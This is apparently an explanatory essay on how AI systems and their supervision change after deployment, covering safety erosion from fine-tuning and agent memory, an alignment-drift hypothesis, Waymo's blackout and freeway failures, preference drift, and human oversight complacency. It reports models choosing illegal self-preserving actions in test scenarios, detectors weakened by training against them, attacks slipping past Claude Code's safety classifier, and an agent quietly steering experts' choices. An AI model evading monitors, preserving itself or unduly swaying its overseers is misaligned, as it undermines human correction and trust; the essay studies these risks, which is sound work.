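Longer training on harmless data can weaken safety without any such preparation. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained versions of Mistral and Llama on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. Across the six possible orders, both models complied with more harmful requests after this training than before. Much of the variation depended on which task came last.

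When 500 examples of good behaviour were mixed in for every 5,000 task examples, Mistral's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell to an average of 51 percentage points below its original level, but it also refused 53 points more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A gentler method, which trained the model to keep its original output probabilities on the same examples, reduced harmful compliance by 5 points and raised needless refusals by 5. Preserving the original model's behaviour was a modest goal, since a 51-point drop means it must have complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

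The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests monitoring the internal mechanisms behind refusals instead of testing behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado studied one candidate, a direction in the model's internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusing. The method that reduced harmful compliance most also changed this direction more than the gentler method did. Removing the direction left most of Llama's refusals intact. Monitoring this direction alone could therefore raise a false alarm about a model that had become more cautious.

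### Drift over many updates

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) propose the **alignment drift hypothesis**, which holds that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests.

One argument is that there may be many more ways to be misaligned than to be aligned, so random changes tend to lead away from alignment. Developers can then remove only the misalignment that their tests detect. Suppose one update in 100 makes a model misaligned, and developers catch and undo nine in ten of these. If the tests never find the rest, the chance that the model has become misaligned is about 10% after 100 updates and 63% after 1,000.

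This calculation assumes that every update is equally risky. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how quickly they drifted and in whether tests could detect their misalignment. Agents that drifted quickly and detectably soon disappeared, and new ones took on the traits of the current population. The share of aligned agents therefore fell only logarithmically with the number of steps. How fast it fell depended on how many agents in the starting population drifted slowly. In a second simulation, training against a misalignment detector gradually made the detector less reliable, unless evading it also made the model worse at its work.

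A small experiment by Clymer and colleagues was inconclusive. They trained Llama-3-70B on general instructions that neither rewarded nor discouraged alignment, and then gave it scenarios in which it could break the law to preserve itself. Its behavior changed little. With GPT-4o mini, misaligned choices became more common and then less common again, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis is either wrong or harmless in practice. They also point out that misalignment that stays hidden from tests is a very specific condition, so it isn't obvious why random changes would produce it.

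In the comments, one reader also argued that damage to a model's safety training would most likely return the model to its earlier habits, which might be bad but would not amount to misaligned goals. The same reader doubted that developers would start with an aligned system at all. Another thought that misalignment increases with a model's abilities, not with the amount of fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured weaker refusals, not new goals, so their results fit the first reader's account at least as well as the hypothesis.

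### Memory

A system can change even if its weights don't. For example, an agent's memory is part of the software around the model, and it grows with use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that behaviour after release depends on the model, the software around it and the setting in which people use it. In their tests of three leading models, the same instruction to help users check answers raised one model's score to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another.

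Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents a memory of past tasks, all of them harmless, and then asked them to do harmful ones. As a control, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The following table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out:

| Model | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Extra instructions |
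|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

In simulated household tasks, the same models' rates rose by 3 to 9 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to the memories, which record how to get things done and so encourage the agent to act. Safety was still declining after 800 steps. Memories of refusing harmful tasks reduced the problem but also made agents refuse harmless tasks.

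*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. Without memory, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After it had stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated, measured safety also declined gradually over 200 training steps.

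These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and the rates come from tests full of harmful requests, so they don't show how often deployed agents cause harm. But the direction of the effect is consistent, and each model was compared with itself before it had any memory. Memory is also easier to repair than weights, since developers can delete it. In May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* criticized AI companies' risk reports, except Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, for not discussing how misalignment might spread during use. It predicts that the risk will grow as agents retain more from one task to the next.

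Memory can also cause harm when nobody asks for anything harmful. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI office assistant in a medical practice that has stored notes about one diabetic patient. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. To measure such failures, the researchers saved copies of an agent's memory at different stages and tested each copy, along with an agent that had no memory, on the same questions. Across several designs, violations due to memory tended to increase as the memory grew.

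The fixed questions were necessary because counting violations over time can be misleading. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also had agents process 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the US energy company, from January 2000 to August 2001. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory. As the company approached collapse, there were more emails, and their subjects became more sensitive.

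## When the environment changes after release

Enron's collapse was an exogenous shift, because it would have happened whatever software read the company's emails. Systems in everyday use face such shifts too. Driverless taxis are a good example because they have already lost much of their supervision. Alphabet's Waymo runs thousands of them in US cities. It relies on what it calls a safety case, an argument from test results and other evidence that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and has no theorem that limits their regret. Few deployed systems have a proved guarantee, so their histories can test the assumption that the world stays the same, but not the theorems that depend on it.

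### From the driver's seat to a remote desk

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group. The cars have no one in the driver's seat, so the closest thing to a mentor is a remote agent who answers queries from the car.

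Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these agents respond when a car requests information, and that the car can accept or reject their advice. The agents don't watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, so Waymo used about one hour of agent time for every 340 miles.

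### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They can do this alone, but sometimes they ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also sent a "concentrated spike" of requests for confirmation, and the agents fell behind.

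Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that the first traffic signals went dark at about noon and that there were no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level. Answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest ended with people retrieving the car. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Some cars must have stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco points out, so the several reports of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis confused stops with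 cars. Waymo did not disclose in either account how many cars were waiting for an answer at the same time.

At least three Waymo cars also got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

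Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A car that was uncertain sent a request for help and waited, as its designers intended. Requesting help is always a good choice in Plaut and colleagues' model, because the mentor answers within the same step. Liaw and Plaut's agent has no mentor, but it can always safely do nothing. A car in an intersection, however, may wait many minutes for an answer, and doing nothing blocks the road.

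### When every car asks at once

A company can employ far fewer agents than it has cars because the cars normally need help at different times. Waymo's figures are not public, so the ones here are invented. Suppose 800 cars each ask a question every two hours on average, and each question takes an agent 30 seconds. On average, 3.3 cars need an agent at any moment. If the cars' needs are independent, the standard deviation is 1.8, and ten agents are plenty because more than ten cars need one only about 0.07% of the time.

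This changes if the cars tend to need help together. Let n be the number of cars, p the chance that a given car needs an agent at a given moment, and ρ the correlation between any two cars. The variance of the number of cars that need an agent is

n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

With 800 cars and a correlation of only 0.01, the last factor is about 9, so the standard deviation triples to 5.5. The average is still 3.3, so a manager who looked only at the average query rate would see no difference between the two fleets.

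A power cut makes the needs of all the cars in the area rise together. Suppose each affected car now asks a question after every 15 minutes of driving, eight times as often as usual. Ten agents can answer 20 questions a minute, which is exactly what 300 moving cars produce. If the power cut affects more than 300 cars, the rest end up waiting:

| Cars affected | Cars waiting or being helped | Time to get an answer |
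|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 7 | about half a minute |
| 400 | about 100 | about 5 minutes |
| 800 | about 500 | about 25 minutes |

The last two rows show the numbers at which the queue stops growing, which it does only because waiting cars don't send new questions. With 800 cars, more than 300 are waiting after 15 minutes. To keep up with all 800, the company would need about 27 agents, who would be busy only an eighth of the time on an ordinary day.

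The table also shows why a small outage is a poor test for a large one. With 200 cars, the system seems to work perfectly, and nothing suggests that four times as many cars would mean a wait 50 times as long. Waymo had a similar experience, reporting that its confirmation checks were effective during smaller outages.

The guarantees for agents that ask for help limit the total number of questions one agent asks over a whole run, but they don't prevent those questions from all arriving on one afternoon. Copies of the same agent make such a surge more likely, because they have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to discover them at the same time.

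More agents might not have been enough in San Francisco. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also affected mobile phone networks, and that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the street. The same change can therefore make cars need help and prevent them from getting it. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS, a center for law and technology at Stanford University, warns that agents who treat each car separately may find such a jam hard to clear, because one car may have to move before another can act on an agent's advice.

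### One answer for many cars

The cars' requests were nearly all the same question, so one decision by a person can now replace many separate answers. Waymo can mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there more context and reduces the number of requests. Waymo also has a new internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner.

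The alert uses the query rate to detect drift. One car's query about a dark traffic signal might only mean a broken light, but queries from hundreds of cars within minutes are strong evidence that something has changed. The alert works only for changes that the cars detect and send queries about.

A drawback of the blackout marker is that it makes the cars request confirmation less often in unusual conditions. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger scale. Tapering supervision this way seems reasonable for dark signals, because the rule for a four-way stop is well known and the cars had crossed thousands of dark signals by the time the agents were overwhelmed. But the marker covers only power cuts. After an earthquake, the cars might request confirmation that a bridge is safe, and the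 same answer might not be right for every bridge.

Outside critics were more concerned about capacity. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the incident showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager replied that the company analyzes demand in detail and can add agents as needed. Another said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not give numbers. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, said Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters. The same is true of the ten agents in the example, because the team was sized for the usual query rate.

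### Closed freeways

Waymo's cars also drove into construction zones on freeways, in some cases because they hadn't recognized the zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, lists one such event in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five more on April 19. In each case, a car drove past a ramp closure sign. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction.

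A closed lane is like the door of ward 7, except that road workers mark it with signs and cones, so the car has the information it needs. Waymo gave two possible causes, which could occur together: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards too heavily. In either case, remote agents are little help unless the car requests it. A car that detects nothing unusual has nothing to prompt a request, and neither did the CoinRun agents that had no internal representation of the coin.

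Waymo restricted freeway driving after both groups of events. In June it updated the software in all 3,871 affected vehicles, and on June 25 it began returning to freeways. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also let agents do more to help a car that had already entered a construction zone.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found earlier corrections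 had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including those outside California.

Waymo described the episodes as largely isolated and reported no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 incident. The November events show that a good result after one correction was not enough to justify removing the driver. They don't show that the June update was useless, because Waymo's cars may have handled many other closures correctly. Comparing the failure rates before and after the update would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered. Waymo has returned to its original form of supervision on freeways, where it continues to test its cars with trained specialists behind the wheel.

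NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that could make Waymo's cars slow down for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road without stopping. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps while it worked on a full remedy. Weather limits are meant to keep cars in conditions for which there is good evidence about their safety. They don't make the cars better at handling floods, and they depend on someone recognizing dangerous weather in time.

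### How a good average can hide a rare failure

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to the company's own comparison. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes instead of just over 1,000. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

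The comparison depends on some adjustments. Many people don't report minor injury crashes to the police, so Waymo corrected the human figure by assuming that 32% go unreported. It also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It could not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

An independent study by IIHS researchers found a similar result. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68%. That 68% estimate is based on only 64 Waymo crashes. This broader crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study relied on Waymo for the number of miles, which other companies do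 not provide.

These averages can stay good even if the fleet fails badly when conditions change, partly because a single day has so little effect on them. At four million miles a week, the fleet drives about 570,000 miles a day. Suppose that on one day it had ten times as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. That would be a disastrous day, with about 21 crashes, but it would only lower the reduction over Waymo's whole record from 82% to 80%.

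Counting crashes also misses other kinds of harm. A stationary car that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes hasn't crashed, so it doesn't affect the 82%. Neither does a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone. We can also learn little about freeways from this comparison, because Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude them.

A large number of miles can overstate the evidence about rare changes. The 271 million miles include very few power cuts on the scale of the one in San Francisco, and the sample size for estimating how well the fleet copes with a citywide blackout is the number of such blackouts, not the number of miles or cars. Similarly, if seven cars with the same software enter construction zones on the same day, the errors may have a single cause, so they are weaker evidence about the general failure rate than seven unconnected errors would be. If a thousand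 cars handle the same closure correctly, that is also closer to one successful test than to a thousand.

Waymo treats the crash figures as a check on past performance. It uses its safety case to decide whether new software is ready for release. The crash figures combine miles driven by many software versions, so the average may not describe the version now on the road.

### Hospitals and language models

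*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) examines a widely used model that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the start of the pandemic, daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but nurses had to deal with them all. The University of Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020. Staff noticed this change within weeks because it produced so many alerts.

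A model can also drift without causing any such disturbance. In the 2017 study *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues trained seven models to predict sudden kidney damage in hospital patients and tested them on data from the following nine years. The models remained just as good at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but they came to overestimate the risk, largely because the injury had become less common. The error grew over time in the simpler statistical models and stayed small in the machine learning models. This drift would do little harm if a hospital used the models only to decide which patients to see first. But staff who acted whenever the predicted risk passed 10% would act too often, and checking only how well the models ranked patients would not reveal why.

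*Time Waits for No One!* (Luu et al., 2022) tested language models much smaller than today's on eight tasks, using news, reviews, scientific papers and social media posts from periods of five years or more. The models did worse when the text came from a different period than their training examples, but the size of the effect varied greatly between tasks. Further training on recent text without answers helped only slightly, while training on recent examples with the correct answers helped much more. This suggests that some of the correct answers had changed, as well as the inputs.

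## When users and supervisors change

When a system learns what people want, the correct answers also change, because people's preferences do. Most methods for learning preferences try to infer a person's **reward function**, a rule that scores every outcome, and assume that each person has a single one that stays fixed. The guarantees for agents that ask for help make a similar assumption about the mentor.

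### One reward function per person

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds this assumption into a game in which a human and a robot act together and earn the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, which is set at random before the first step and stays fixed throughout the game, even if the situation changes. The human observes θ, while the robot has to infer it from the human's behaviour.

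Suppose θ is a nurse's preference for either fast or quiet deliveries, and the robot considers both equally likely at first. The nurse chooses a route for each delivery, and 90% of her choices match her preference. Each quiet route then multiplies the odds of "quiet" over "fast" by nine, and each fast route divides them by nine. If she prefers quiet, she will choose about 90 quiet routes and 10 fast ones in 100 deliveries. The odds of "quiet" will then be 9⁸⁰ to 1, or about 10⁷⁶ to 1, so the robot's beliefs will have converged.

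If she then comes to prefer speed, the robot has to see about 100 more choices before it considers the two preferences equally likely again. For most of that time, it is almost certain that she still has her old preference. In both of its hypotheses, her preference never changes, so its confidence isn't evidence that the preference will last. If the robot also considered hypotheses in which her preference changes, it would have to keep watching her, just as the Bayesian imitator has to keep asking.

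The most common approach to alignment is arguably reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind write in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. A standard formula for the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

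1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. If 73% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, the short answer's score should be higher by 1.

With 10,000 comparisons, the margin of error on the 73% who prefer the short answer is only about one percentage point. But if tastes change and only 27% now prefer it, its score should be 1 below the other answer's, while a reward model trained once still scores it 1 above. More comparisons from before the change would only make the estimate of the old preference more precise. Adding new comparisons doesn't immediately solve the problem either, because with equal numbers from before and after, the model predicts 50%, which is wrong for both periods.

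A person's latest preference may not always be the right target. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change what a person values, so an assistant that anchors someone to their current values might keep them from such experiences. They also cite Richard Pettigrew, who proposes that a rational choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves.

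### An assistant that follows drifting values

Tomašev and colleagues model an assistant that keeps learning. In their model, V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that would suit current conditions best. All three are points in the same space, where one axis might be how much someone cares about privacy. For one user and one assistant, the equations are

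rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M).

Here w is how quickly the user adapts to new conditions, λ is how quickly the assistant learns, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate of her. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" but acknowledge that it may be seen as a type of AI influence.

If conditions change at a constant speed v, then E, V and M all eventually move at that speed. The second equation then requires λ(V − M) = v, so the gap between the user and the assistant is v/λ. If v is 0.02 per month and λ is 0.1 per month, the gap is 0.2. The assistant's estimate then moves by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per month, the same speed as the user, so the gap stays constant. This gap doesn't depend on α, because α affects only the first equation and the user still ends up moving at speed v.

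A stronger pull does make both of them fall further behind conditions. The user's distance from E is (α + λ)v/(λw). The following table uses w = 0.05, and its last column shows how long the user would take to make up half of a single sudden change:

| Pull (α) | Gap between user and assistant | User's distance from E | Assistant's distance from E | Months to make up half of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
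| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 80 |

The user might not notice the difference between these rows, because she can only compare her own values with the assistant's behaviour. In the model, the probability that she uses the assistant depends only on the gap between the two. With the paper's default settings, a gap of 0.2 means she uses it 82% of the time, whether her values are 0.4 or 2.4 away from those that would suit her circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". In one of their simulations of a large sudden change, a population with α = 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily, while one with α = 0.1 soon recovered.

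If the assistant stops learning, the gap grows without limit. Without a pull on the user, the gap grows by 0.02 per month, or 0.24 per year. With a pull of α = 0.1, it eventually grows only a third as fast, because the frozen assistant slows the user's change. A developer who measured only how well the assistant matched its user would consider the slower growth an improvement.

Learning less and less often has a similar effect. If the assistant observes the user's values only a fraction q of the time, its average learning rate is qλ and the gap is about v/(qλ). At q = 10%, the gap is 2 instead of 0.2. If the user's values drift steadily, an agent whose query rate goes to zero therefore falls further and further behind them, even if it never stops asking completely.

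The formula v/λ depends on several assumptions:

- Conditions always change in the same direction. If the user's values took monthly steps of 0.02 in random directions, the typical gap would be only about 0.05.
- The assistant observes the user's values directly, which no real assistant can do.
- The assistant moves towards where the user is now and doesn't anticipate where she is going. One that also estimated the speed of change could eliminate the gap under constant drift, but it would overshoot if the drift stopped.

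Tomašev and colleagues also prove that a stronger pull always leaves the pair worse off under constant drift. This is partly because the model leaves out any benefit, such as better advice, that stronger influence might bring. In the model, success also means fitting in with current conditions, although the paper doesn't claim this is ethically right and notes that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. The parameter values are illustrative, so the model doesn't show how quickly real assistants go out of date.

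### New uses and new users

The tasks people give an AI system can change substantially within months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. A safety test based on October's mix would have given writing and data analysis about half the weight they had by April.

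The users also changed, and the fastest-growing groups outside software were in management, sales and law. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The 99.9th percentile for the length of a stretch of independent work rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 in January, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the only cause.

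A change in users can change a system's failure rate even if the model stays the same. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that tests of the model alone treat the user population as fixed or irrelevant. In Anthropic's data, 77% of sessions with novices were at least partly successful, compared with 91% to 92% for users with at least intermediate skill. If novices rose from 10% to 30% of sessions and these rates stayed the same, the share of failed sessions would rise from about 10% to 13%.

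These figures come from one product, and a language model classified the sessions. Some of the shift may also be a response to improvements in Claude Code itself rather than to outside causes.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers look for whatever a safeguard misses, so a fixed safeguard can become less effective even if ordinary use doesn't change.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests of auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the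 attacks, including those Apollo had shared, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The repair therefore helped against more than the attacks that prompted it. But an attacker who can study the repaired classifier is a harder test than a hidden set of attacks. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chance could differ. The 7% also isn't an estimate of the failure rate in everyday use, because these attacks were more malicious than ordinary traffic.

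Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and all 720 attempts on each model failed. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate on each model would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result, the effective sample size is closer to 72, and the limit is about 4%. The testers had optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, so neither limit applies to attacks designed for the newer ones.

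Auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. This renewed supervision is useful if the user is still paying attention.

### More freedom and more interruptions

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's remote agents were too busy to answer. A supervisor can also supervise badly while answering every request promptly. The proofs that assume a fixed mentor exclude changes in supervision, but people who work with AI agents do change how they supervise them.

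Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. People increasingly turn this off as they gain experience. The Decoder reports from Anthropic's autonomy study that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, which rises to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

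Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to stop the agent mid-task. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. For example, a nurse might stop approving every door the hospital robot goes through and watch only when it approaches the isolation ward, in which case she would answer fewer requests but might prevent more harm.

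People seem to pay more attention to the decisions they care about. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to perform individual actions. They also make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, compared with 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

The agent's own questions are another form of supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask questions more than twice as often as people interrupt it, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments.

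But the number of interruptions doesn't show how many errors people catch. Someone who no longer rejects actions in advance has to interrupt to correct the same errors, so interruptions could rise even if supervision got worse. An interruption may also come too late to undo the harm. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible, or about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, so the figures may partly reflect differences between heavy users and others.

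### Approval without attention

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. By August, the figure was 97%. A high approval rate could just mean that most requests are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment to test whether people notice a dangerous one.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which the system never ran. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

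The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more requests, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits **automation complacency**, a tendency to check a system less carefully as it appears to work well, though tiredness could have the same effect.

Human review added very little to the classifier. People caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so both together would have caught 89.6% instead of 89.0%. Given their overall success rate, people would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

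The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the result than ordinary users would. Anthropic also had a reason to favour auto mode, since it published the results when it made auto mode the default. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

An agent trained on these approvals would learn that dangerous commands are acceptable. Its regret would still be low, because regret measures its performance only against its mentor's.

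### Experts who follow the agent

Experts may also defer to an agent on questions with no clearly correct answer. In October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomized trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each analyzed data with Claude Code and recommended whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advice programme or end it. The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. The participants didn't know that a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. The agent made the strongest honest case for that option.

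Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance. When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

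KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The main effect is probably too large for the late registration to explain.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. The agent also helped people avoid errors. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that serious flaws appeared in 6% of the analyses with AI, compared with 55% of those without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The supervisor's judgment may therefore become better on average but less independent. Suppose ten teams use the same agent, with the same preference, for one such decision. If each team follows it 86% of the time, all ten will agree with it 22% of the time, whereas ten teams that tossed coins would all agree only 0.2% of the time.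 A regulator who counted the ten results as independent confirmation would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

Supervision can also improve with practice. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how people checked an agent's code that contained hidden defects, such as a refund calculation error. In 23 of 71 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as running an existing example again or asking the agent to check its own work. Participants checked the code better in the second round of the study.

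### Losing the skill to supervise

A supervisor who rarely does the work may forget how to do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires, and that the design of current agents makes this worse. They want developers and employers to support critical judgment and counteract the loss of skill. Their position paper draws on research about automation, so it doesn't measure how much skill the supervisors of AI agents lose.

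Experiments rarely measure how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials in which algorithms helped people make decisions. Only 51 of them (19%) dealt with such changes.

Wang and Baiocchi define separate effects that such trials should measure. Suppose a tool advises nurses on which patients need urgent care, with these invented results:

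| Nurse's past experience with the tool | Does she have it now? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 80% |
| None | Yes | 90% |
| One year | Yes | 86% |
| One year | No | 72% |

The tool's immediate effect is a gain of 10 points. The **habituation effect**, which compares nurses who are used to the tool with nurses who have it for the first time, is a loss of 4 points, so the total gain is 6 points. The **skilling effect**, which compares nurses who have just lost the tool with nurses who never had it, is a loss of 8 points. A hospital that looked only at the total would be right to keep the tool but would not know that its nurses had become worse at working without it. This matters most when the tool fails, or when conditions change and someone has to judge whether its advice is still good.

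Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all of these effects with a trial in which some people have the tool throughout, others never have it, and further groups gain or lose it at different times. A common alternative is to randomize, for each patient, whether the nurse sees the tool's advice. The decisions without advice then come from nurses whose skills may already have declined, and any such decline makes the tool look better. In the extreme case, the measured gain would be 14 points (86% against 72%) instead of 6.

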